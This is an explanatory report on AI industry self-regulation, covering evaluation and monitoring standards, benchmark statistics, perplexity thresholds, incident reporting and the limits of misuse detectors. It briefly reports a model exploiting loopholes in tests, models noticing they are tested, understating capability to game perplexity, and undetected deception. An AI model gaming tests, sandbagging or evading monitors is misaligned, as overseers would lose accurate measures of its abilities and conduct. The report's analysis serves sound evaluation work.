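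Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight of their AI safety group. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September, from unnamed sources, that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. Li's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a long summary of that report, says that the White House drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

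The new body's working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Li, it would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. The organisers had not decided whether it would test models itself. CAISSI already does some of this testing, but some of the working group doubted that CAISSI had the resources to do all of it. The organisers had also not settled the membership, and expected to leave Meta and many developers of openly released models out of the first round. The new body would itself define which models are advanced enough to need evaluating.

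As far as public reports show, the companies had not launched the authority by early December 2026. The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed on 29 September, may have made the authority less urgent.

The planned AI standards body would lack the compulsory membership, enforcement powers and government oversight of FINRA, to which it has been compared, unless the companies add them. US law requires nearly every brokerage firm that deals with the public to join FINRA, which can fine a firm, expel it, or bar a broker from the industry. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that nobody has set out the AI body's enforcement powers, and a company that dislikes a ruling could presumably leave.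 In July, while a federal version still looked likely, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued that such a regulator's effectiveness would depend on design choices. The companies have since lost or postponed the most important one, government oversight.

### Objections to self-regulation

Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and other critics said much the same. They worry that the new body's founders will write rules they already meet. Li reports that people in the industry also fear the body will create a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models. Both could happen at once. Google already employs the staff to follow such rules and would pay nothing more, but the expense might ruin a company of thirty people.

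A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to concerns about risk by founding another institution.

The chemical industry's experience suggests that sanctions matter. After the Bhopal disaster of 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code, Responsible Care, which at first had no penalty for ignoring it. In 2000, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members were improving their environmental record more slowly than other chemical firms. Firms may have joined to improve their reputations. AI developers are fewer and watch each other more closely, which might make it harder to ignore a code unnoticed, but they have the same incentive.

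Accused of using self-regulation to keep the government out, the three companies can fairly answer that they asked for federal oversight and did not get it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says he would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but sees no need to wait for one. OpenAI also wants a stronger CAISSI and has called for global standards led by the United States. None of this answers the objection about sanctions, which matters little for shared test methods but a great deal for a rule that delays a profitable release.

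### The antitrust suit

A rule of that kind also brings the companies into conflict with competition law. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Hassabis and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They claim that the exchange was an illegal agreement among competitors and that slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. Their lead lawyer also objects to "private self-serving agreements" on safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

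The companies had not commented on the suit when Huamani wrote about it, a day after it was filed. Two of their leaders had already taken positions on the legal problem. Amodei wrote in his essay that the government need not join safety talks between companies but would have to "issue a narrow waiver" for some of them. Altman replied that the work could begin without an exemption.

Each is right about a different kind of standard. US courts usually tolerate competitors agreeing on a test method, because buyers gain from comparable figures and each company can still release what it likes. An agreement to hold products back is close to the classic offence of restricting output, and good motives are a poor defence. The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement existed, which may be difficult if their evidence is an essay and some approving posts.

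Government supervision would change the companies' legal position. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the Securities and Exchange Commission supervised them. Without federal oversight, the companies would lack the protection that lets Wall Street's self-regulators restrain their members. They could not rely on the White House having told them to agree among themselves, because the court held in a 1940 oil price-fixing case that informal approval from officials gives no immunity. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

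## What an evaluation standard prescribes

Most of what standards bodies, institutes and companies have written about evaluating foundation models concerns method. Their documents set out roughly the same steps: state the claim, choose a test, fix the set-up, run the test, then analyse and report the results. The documents differ a good deal in how much they leave to the tester.

ITU-T F.748.77 is the most general of these standards. In CADE's summary, testers first set out the requirements, then prepare the data and test environment, run the tests, analyze the results and possibly publish them. They assess functionality, accuracy, reliability, security, interactivity and real-world applicability. One companion standard, ITU's *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), deals with benchmarks. Another, described in ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation & Assessment*, covers models that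 handle several kinds of data, such as text and images. Its metrics include BLEU, which scores a text by how far its wording overlaps with a reference text, so a good answer in different words can score badly.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) adapts an older family of software-testing standards to AI. Under it, the tester lists a system's risks and then picks techniques that address them, including tests of the data and of the model itself. Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and part 8 is Singapore's draft on text generators.

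NIST AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026, is narrower and more practical. It covers automated benchmarks, which are graded by software. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names technical staff who evaluate AI systems as the main audience. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, built on the draft with its *Best Practice*. Companies write guidance too, such as OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

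| Document | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU-T F.748.77 | Formal standard, December 2025 | Workflow and dimensions for assessing any foundation model | Benchmark details, which are in a companion standard |
| ISO/IEC 42119-2 | Technical Specification, 2025 | Matching software-testing techniques to an AI system's risks | Detailed guidance on red teaming and text generators, which have their own parts |
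| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft best-practice document, January 2026 | Automated benchmarks, from objective to report | Other types of evaluation |
| The network's document | Best-practice document, July 2026 | Automated tests that outside evaluators take from others | Building tests, interpreting results, red teaming, detailed guidance on agents |
| OpenAI's guidance | Company guidance, May 2026 | Outside tests of capabilities and safeguards | How to test what a model tends to do |

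### From the claim to the test

Before running a test, the tester has to write down what the result is supposed to show. The network breaks this into deciding the purpose, defining the ability to be measured, and checking that the test measures it. "Cyber skill" would be too vague a definition, because finding a flaw in source code and breaking into a defended computer network are different abilities. The network advises evaluators to measure such components separately.

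OpenAI sorts claims about a model into three kinds: what it can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with another model. One test set-up rarely suits all three.

Most outside evaluators will use an existing benchmark. The network tells them to record what each benchmark is meant to measure, read some of the questions if they can, and check the difficulty. If every strong model scores near the top, the benchmark is "saturated" and no longer distinguishes between them. Evaluators also have to consider contamination, meaning that the questions may have been in a model's training data. Keeping the questions private reduces that risk but makes the evaluation somewhat less open.

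The NIST draft recommends benchmarks for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). The network also warns that automation draws evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. Software can instantly grade a multiple-choice question about chemistry, but it will struggle to judge whether a model's laboratory plan would work, even though the ability to write such a plan may be more important.

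### Fixing the test set-up

The network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts need not be. A prompt that suits one model may work poorly for another, and the second model's low score would then be weak evidence of what it could do.

The surrounding software matters even more for agents. OpenAI calls this software the "harness". It consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control program that let a model work through a long task. A harness that retries failed steps may let a model finish a job it never completes in a simpler harness. The computing budget also has a large effect. In a cyberattack test by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited by OpenAI, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

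OpenAI recommends that evaluators call such a result a lower bound and consider reporting the expected cost of a success. For example, if an attack works in only 2 percent of attempts and each attempt costs $20, a criminal could still expect to succeed for about $1,000.

OpenAI also asks outside evaluators to test its models with at least Codex, its own coding agent, and suggests the open-source Codex CLI as a fixed harness for comparing coding agents from different companies. The second suggestion may conflict with F.748.77, which calls for assessment tools that don't favour particular models, because Codex CLI may suit OpenAI's models best. OpenAI's guidance also permits using several harnesses chosen in advance, which would be fairer.

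Evaluators who tune prompts to get a model's best performance may end up with prompts that work only on the questions used for tuning. The network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets: two to five questions for exploration, typically 70–80 percent for tuning, and 20–30 percent for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the final set during tuning. The network calls failing to keep the sets separate one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of work.

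The tester then records the settings, including the model version, the company serving it, how much reasoning it is allowed, the number of attempts, and whether its safeguards are on. Internet access needs particular care because a model that can search the web may look up the answers.

### Running and scoring the test

The network advises evaluators to run a small batch first to catch errors, keep complete logs, and read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. If another language model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of its grades. Evaluators should also report any sign that the model recognised it was being tested, although the absence of such signs doesn't prove that it was unaware.

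Reading transcripts can change a result substantially. METR, a non-profit evaluator, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting loopholes in the tests. When METR stopped counting those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

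The scoring rule matters as well. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, an evaluator could report any of these figures:

- 70 percent, the average success rate;
- 99.8 percent, the chance of at least one success (1 − 0.3⁵);
- 84 percent, the chance of succeeding at least three times;
- 17 percent, the chance of succeeding every time (0.7⁵).

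All four figures are correct. Someone worried about cyberattacks should look at 99.8 percent, because an attacker can keep trying. A bank that lets the model make payments should care more about 17 percent.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a letter from Princeton University researchers, criticises the draft for treating repeated runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models. They found that accuracy rose steadily in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while overall reliability improved only marginally. They point out that a model that always fails the same 30 percent of tasks is easier to manage than one with the same average score that fails unpredictably.

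### How precise a score is

Suppose Alder, the imaginary model from the opening example, answers 170 of 200 benchmark questions correctly, a score of 85 percent. If the questions are a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones, the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.5 percentage points. This measures how much the score would typically vary from sample to sample. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95 percent margin of error, about 5 points. If many such samples were drawn, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain Alder's true score.

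The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. A benchmark might have five questions about each of forty passages, so a model that misinterprets one passage gets several answers wrong. If the correlation within each group is 0.3, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin becomes about 7 points.

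A rival that scores 88 percent on the same benchmark has therefore shown no clear lead. The totals alone can't show which model is better, but the results for each question might. If the two models disagreed on only six questions, scattered across different passages, and the rival got all six right, that would be fairly good evidence that the rival is better. If they disagreed on thirty and the rival won eighteen, its lead could easily be luck. This is a strong practical reason to publish the results for each question, as the NIST draft suggests evaluators consider doing.

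The network's split between tuning and final questions further widens the margin of error for small benchmarks. Reserving a quarter of 200 questions for the final score leaves only 50 to calculate it from, and the margin at a score of 85 percent is then about 10 points, even without grouping. The network acknowledges in a footnote that its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of questions in each set matters more.

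So far the margins have referred to a larger pool of questions, but an evaluator may care only about the 200 in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that might have been in the set.

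For benchmark accuracy, the only uncertainty comes from the model's inconsistency, since it may answer the same question differently on another run. Generalised accuracy adds the luck of which questions the authors happened to choose. In Alder's case the total variance of a single answer is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Suppose 0.04 of that comes from inconsistency and the remaining 0.0875 from differences between questions. Ignoring the grouping, the margins are:

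| Runs of each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 4.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 4.1 points |

More runs can establish almost exactly how Alder does on these 200 questions, but they help much less in estimating how it would do on the larger pool. The tester needs more questions for that. NIST's *New Report* notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A company might then truthfully advertise a lead on a benchmark even though that lead is weak evidence of how the models compare on other questions.

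Keller and colleagues also propose a statistical model that jointly estimates each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. In its simplest form, the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer equals ability minus difficulty. An AI model therefore has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly when the two are equal, and about an 88 percent chance when its ability is two units higher. With data from 22 AI models on three benchmarks, the method often gave narrower margins of error for generalised accuracy than simple averaging, but it required more assumptions about how difficulty varies.

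The estimates can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. Different questions may be hard for models than for people, or the labels may be wrong. Either way, a tester who used those labels to choose "easy" and "hard" questions would not get quite the test they intended.

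### Measuring help to people

A benchmark measures what a model does alone, but many worries about misuse concern what a person can do with its help. Researchers measure this with an uplift study, in which they randomly assign people to do the same task with or without the model and compare the results. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating this kind of help. "SI" is the US government's new name for AI. Comments on the draft are open until 22 February 2027.

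Such a document has to deal with problems that rarely arise in automated testing. Human participants are expensive to recruit and pay, so the groups are small. If 18 of 60 people succeed with the model and 12 of 60 succeed without it, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points. That result is consistent both with the model making no difference and with it more than doubling the success rate.

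Researchers also have to decide what the comparison group may use. The network gives an internet search as an example, but by late 2026 an ordinary search may itself return AI-written answers. A new model would also look less helpful if the comparison group had last year's chatbot. Researchers can validly use a search without AI to measure the total effect of using the model, or last year's chatbot to measure what the new release adds.

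### Why pass marks are rare

None of this determines what score is good enough, and evaluation standards seldom do. The network explicitly leaves out how to interpret results. NIST and OpenAI go somewhat further by telling evaluators to state what a result supports and to what extent, but this guidance still covers only reporting.

Foundation models have many uses, and a score that is good enough for drafting emails may be far too low for calculating drug doses. In August 2026 NIST published a draft on designing evaluations for particular purposes, and its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) notes that requirements and methods can vary significantly between uses. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), organisations would build their own assessments in four stages instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. Corporate Compliance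 Insights, a trade publication, welcomes this approach and warns that a passing score can create misplaced confidence.

A pass mark would also need a fixed test set-up, and both would become outdated. A limit based on what a model can do with 10 million tokens is a poor guide to what it could do for an attacker who can afford 100 million. Drafters could raise the token budget, but computing prices and harness quality would keep changing after they finished.

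When a score's margin of error extends across a limit, the decision depends on who bears the burden of proof, which statistics can't determine. Suppose that Alder's 200 questions test skills useful for cyberattacks, and that a standard bars the release of any model whose true score is above 90 percent. Alder scored 85 percent with a margin of 7 points, so its true score could be anywhere from 78 to 92 percent. The company may release Alder if a regulator has to prove that it is over the limit, but not if the company has to prove that it is under.

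Drafters also have a more practical reason to prescribe a method rather than a threshold. Committees that work by consensus and include companies agree on methods much more easily.

Other industries do set thresholds. The Princeton researchers point out that before aircraft systems enter service, they have to meet reliability targets based on how serious a failure would be. For the worst failures on large airliners, the usual target is no more than about one failure per billion flight hours. The researchers want reliability thresholds to inform decisions about deploying AI as well.

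Testing looks feasible for a model with a narrow job. A tester can show with 95 percent confidence that a customer-service agent makes a serious error in fewer than one case in a thousand by running about 3,000 independent cases without a serious error. Software can run that many, but the result holds only if the cases resemble what customers will actually ask. There is no obvious equivalent test for a model with no fixed purpose.

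### The dispute over perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers across the industry agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show adequate safeguards before passing each one, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

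Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage one token at a time and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of those probabilities:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the probabilities multiply to 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity means better predictions.

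The measure needs no harness, grader or rule about attempts, so it avoids most of the choices that make benchmark scores hard to compare. It also doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does when every model gets nearly all the questions right.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. This training can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

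Developers could easily game a perplexity test if they supplied the probabilities themselves. A company could make its model appear less capable than it is by making all of the model's predictions less confident, which can worsen perplexity without changing which token is ranked most likely.

A careful standard could address some of these problems. It could require an independent tester to use unpublished text and to measure perplexity per character, because models divide text into tokens differently. It could also require a test before reinforcement learning starts, with direct access to the model. But perplexity would still not reflect what the model learns in later training, and a limit on it would give developers a reason to put more of their effort into that training. Kaplan's objection is strongest on this point, because more careful testing would not change what perplexity measures.

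Comparing models with people is also difficult. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, which is not superhuman in general. Perplexity might still help to rank models, but the human score isn't a natural place to set the limit.

The amount of computing used in training, which some laws already use as a threshold, has its own weakness, because it can miss advanced models. California's law on frontier models applies above 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan writes that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art.

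Developers could probably agree within months on a procedure for measuring perplexity. They would still have to choose the threshold at which a company must stop and prove that its safeguards are adequate. Because they are competitors, agreeing on that threshold would carry an antitrust risk that agreeing on a test method mostly avoids.

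## What a monitoring standard would have to prescribe

Monitoring is much harder to standardise than testing because evaluators usually know the right answers to their questions, whereas after release often nobody checks the model's answers. Two laboratories can run the same benchmark on Alder, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, but a bank that uses Alder needs to watch for wrong payments, and a school needs to watch for other problems. The records are also scattered. The developer may hold the conversations while the bank knows which payments went wrong, and they may not be free to share their records with each other.

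NIST had a draft on how to run automated tests by January 2026. Its publication on monitoring, two months later, only catalogued the difficulties.

### NIST's catalogue of monitoring problems

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) catalogues gaps (neglected areas) and barriers (known obstacles) in monitoring. It defines monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, of an AI system that is at least partly in use. In April and May 2025, NIST's AI centre held three workshops for 33 federal officials, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from NIST's AI consortium. Staff also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops and papers into six categories of monitoring and separated the gaps from the barriers.

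| Category | Question | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Comparing models systematically; setting baselines and thresholds | Detecting gradual decline; lack of reliable reference answers; cost of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Indirect costs, such as human labour | Logs scattered across many machines |
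| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Who the users are, what they intend and how they behave; feedback between people and AI; unused usage data | Burden of collecting feedback |
| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | None listed separately | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the model |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Few organisations track breaches of their terms of service | Complex, changing rules |
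| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measuring benefits; harms too diffuse for incident logs | Tracking models that anyone can download |

The distinction between a gap and a barrier is not sharp. NIST's web summary lists detecting deceptive behaviour as a gap. The table also makes security look easier than it is, because Rao and colleagues list most of its problems, such as how to report flaws, with those that affect every category. These shared problems include a lack of trusted methods, poor visibility into models, rapid change, weak incentives and cost. One participant complained that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results.

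Participants also raised questions that apply across the categories. They asked who should monitor a system, who must fix the problems found, and how often to monitor. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" They disagreed or were unsure about whether monitoring should depend on the level of risk, which test metrics still work after release, how to divide the work between software and people, and how monitoring differs from an audit.

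All of this is good evidence of what practitioners worry about, but poor evidence of how common or serious each problem is. The participants were invited or volunteered, and over half of those at the largest workshop described themselves as academic researchers.

### Records, access and privacy

A monitoring standard would first have to prescribe what the company records. If Alder makes a wrong payment in April, an investigator will want to know which version was running, what the user asked for, which tools Alder used and whether its safeguards were on.

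Standards bodies have made more progress on logging than on most of these questions. National bodies voted on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (ISO/IEC, 2025), between November 2025 and February 2026. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the later final draft contains requirements and an information model for recording events, and is meant for use with a risk management system. A company's own risk assessment will presumably, then, decide much of what it logs. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) reported in June that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached the enquiry stage. Neither text was final at that point.

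Deciding who may read the logs is harder. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that developers often don't know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them pass the information on. Those businesses may have promised their customers privacy, and the law may forbid them to share personal data without consent. Even with names removed, times and details can identify a user. Publishing only totals protects users better, but an investigator can't reconstruct an accident from totals.

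A standard could combine these approaches. Outsiders might see totals, and company reviewers might open a conversation only after an alert and delete it after a fixed period. The standard would also have to state who may override those limits when someone has been seriously hurt.

In January 2026 ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a method for checking such records continuously, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems*. A company identifies the requirements that apply to its system and turns them into measurable quantities. Software measures these repeatedly and updates the system's conformity status. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* contrasts this with audit documents that describe how a system worked months ago.

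ETSI's worked examples are a support-ticket assistant that must not leak personal information and a system that forecasts demand. Both have a narrow job, so it is fairly clear what to measure. Alder's developer would have to decide what to measure for thousands of different uses before the method could help.

### Common formats for incident reports

A standard also has to define an incident. The most influential definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) uses the OECD's distinction between an incident, in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm, and a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Harm includes injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights, and damage to property,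 communities or the environment.

Perset and colleagues collected 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes, including a database of product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the schemes and added 19 that supplied other essential details. Only seven of the resulting 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the event, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and type of harm.

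The date, country, developer and name of the AI system are all optional fields, so someone hurt by a chatbot can file a report without knowing which version they used. But a regulator could not rely on such reports to count incidents for each model or notice a rise after an update. Countries may make more of the fields mandatory.

At the OECD's request, SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI, is turning this format into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Garris, describes a working draft with 36 data elements and a target date of October 2027. The draft defines an incident as any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. An OECD hazard would therefore be an ISO/IEC incident, and two countries using different definitions could publish very different totals for the same events.

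ETSI finished sooner, publishing *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Common Container* in March 2026. It puts the 29 OECD criteria into a record that computers can exchange. A companion document, *AI Common Incident Expression (AICIE) Global Framework* (2026), describes a decentralised network in which anyone with a server can announce an incident database. While writing the companion document, the drafters found that people working on AI safety needed different information from people working on AI security.

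It is not always clear which of the two groups should handle an incident. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, proposed separating attacks on an AI system from harm that results from its misuse or malfunction. Sean McGregor, whose slides NIST also published, argued that misuse is a security incident if the company's safeguards were supposed to prevent it. If someone got Alder to break its rules and write malicious software, the event could fit both categories, and two agencies might each wait for the other to act.

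Garris says that ISO/IEC 25870 will not settle who must report an incident, to whom, or which incidents are serious enough to report. It will not explain how to run a reporting system either. A standards committee could write a deadline, but companies would have little reason to meet it unless a law or contract gave someone the authority to demand the report. Draft EU guidance sets deadlines of 15 days or less, according to BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the guidance does not address the most capable general-purpose models.

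The right recipient and deadline also depend on the purpose of the reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes the policy goal among seven dimensions on which reporting systems differ. American pilots can report unintentional mistakes confidentially to NASA instead of the aviation regulator, and usually escape a penalty if they do so promptly. This encourages them to report mistakes that others can learn from. But a regulator that may need to stop a dangerous AI model needs the developer's name quickly, so a single reporting channel would probably serve both purposes badly.

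Without reliable incident reporting, researchers rely on news coverage. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents collects them from media reports, so a rise in its figures may partly reflect journalists' growing interest in AI.

### NIST's mathematical argument for continuous updating

A monitoring standard would also have to specify how often a company must update its safeguards. On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that, in its view, supports continuous monitoring and updating instead of a "one and done" approach to security. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* by NIST scientist Vassilev (2026), extends Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which limits what a finite set of mathematical rules can prove.

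Vassilev considers a policy that blocks certain prompts and a checker, a program that accepts a statement only when it has a valid proof of it. He first assumes that prompts can be any length and that computing power is unlimited. The set of forbidden prompts is then infinite, because adding irrelevant words to one produces another. The argument follows a version of Gödel's theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974:

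1. Consider the statement "every program that outputs prompt x is longer than n bits". There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
2. Write a program that searches through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes up only about log₂ n bits. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
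4. If the program ever output a prompt, it would disprove the statement that the checker had just accepted. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt, although it is true of infinitely many.

The theorem doesn't establish NIST's conclusion that some prompt will always get past a finite set of safeguards. It shows that the checker can't prove a fact about the shortest program that outputs a prompt, which is separate from whether the prompt is harmful or whether the safeguards would stop it. The proof takes x from the prompts that the policy already blocks. The theorem would hold even if a safeguard refused every prompt, so that nobody could get past it.

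Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length. Vassilev gives a second version of the theorem for them, which assumes that there are far fewer rules than possible harmful prompts. This version is weaker because n can't grow without limit. A program can always output a prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself. The argument therefore works only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than the longest forbidden prompts.

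Neither version gives a failure rate. The theorem applies equally to safeguards that fail once in a thousand attacks and safeguards that fail once in a billion. It also applies to safeguards that the company updated this morning, since they are still finite. The proof therefore can't show that updating safeguards is better than leaving them alone, or how often a standard should require updates. Vassilev argues that new rules make attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old policy may not work against the new one, but this doesn't follow from the theorem.

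The better case for updating is practical. NIST recommends that companies keep searching for weaknesses, fix the ones they find and prepare to recover quickly from the rest, so that an attack eventually takes more resources than attackers have. This advice would be just as sensible without the theorem, because it rests on experience with attackers.

### Why requiring a detector is not enough

If some attacks will get through, a standard might require companies to run a detector that flags harmful sessions. Suppose Alder handles 10 million sessions a day and 100 of them are harmful. The detector catches 95 percent of the harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the others.

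| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 95 | about 10,000 |
| No alert | 5 | about 9,989,900 |

Fewer than 1 percent of the alerts are true. The detector is good, but harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a low false-alarm rate produces mostly false alerts. For half the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 105,000 sessions.

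Reviewing each alert for ten minutes would take about 1,700 hours a day, or roughly 210 people working eight-hour shifts. A company with five reviewers could truthfully say it has a detector and still leave nearly all the alerts unread. If it automatically suspended every flagged account instead, it would cut off about 10,000 innocent users to stop 95 harmful sessions.

Requiring high accuracy would make matters worse, because a program that never raised an alert would classify 99.999 percent of sessions correctly, compared with 99.9 percent for this detector.

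If a second check dismissed 99 percent of the false alerts and kept 90 percent of the true ones, reviewers would have about 186 alerts to read, of which 86 would be true. About nine harmful sessions that the first check had flagged would be missed. A second check would dismiss fewer false alerts if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

The example assumes that the company knows its detector's error rates, but it has to estimate them. If it tested the detector on 10,000 harmless sessions and got ten false alarms, the estimated range for the false-alarm rate would be about 0.04 to 0.16 percent, or roughly 4,000 to 16,000 false alerts a day. The proportion of harmful sessions that the detector misses is even harder to measure. If reviewers read 100,000 randomly chosen sessions without alerts, they would expect to find 0.05 harmful ones. Rao and colleagues describe this problem of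 missing reference answers. Testers can plant known harmful sessions and count how many the detector catches, but real misuse may look different.

A useful standard would therefore have to cover the whole process around the detector. It could require the company to publish both error rates with their margins of error, explain how it measured them, plant test sessions regularly, and have enough reviewers to read alerts within a stated time. It could not require the same share of alerts to be true at every company, because that share depends on how common misuse is. If the number of harmful sessions rose from 100 to 1,000, the share of the same detector's alerts that were true would rise from about 1 percent to 9 percent.

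Drafters would also have to decide how much intrusion on innocent users to accept. With a single detector at these rates, reviewers would read about 105 harmless sessions for every harmful one they found.

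## What a passed evaluation shows about a model

A company could monitor its model less closely if a passed test guaranteed good behaviour after release. Suppose the developer of Alder, the imaginary model from the earlier examples, reasons that Alder passed a standard test and is therefore safe to release. For this to follow, at least four things have to be true:

1. The test measures what its name suggests.
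2. The testers got Alder to show everything it can do.
3. Alder had not met the questions, or close copies of them, during training.
4. Alder behaves the same way from one run to the next, and the same way in use as in testing.

A model passes a test of dangerous ability, such as writing malicious software, by scoring low, but it passes a test of competence or good conduct by scoring high. A fault that inflates scores therefore makes the first kind of test too hard to pass and the second kind too easy.

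### Whether the test measures what it names

Nobody can observe "reasoning" or "harmlessness" directly, so test designers choose tasks to stand in for them. A test has construct validity, a term from psychology, to the degree that its score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure.

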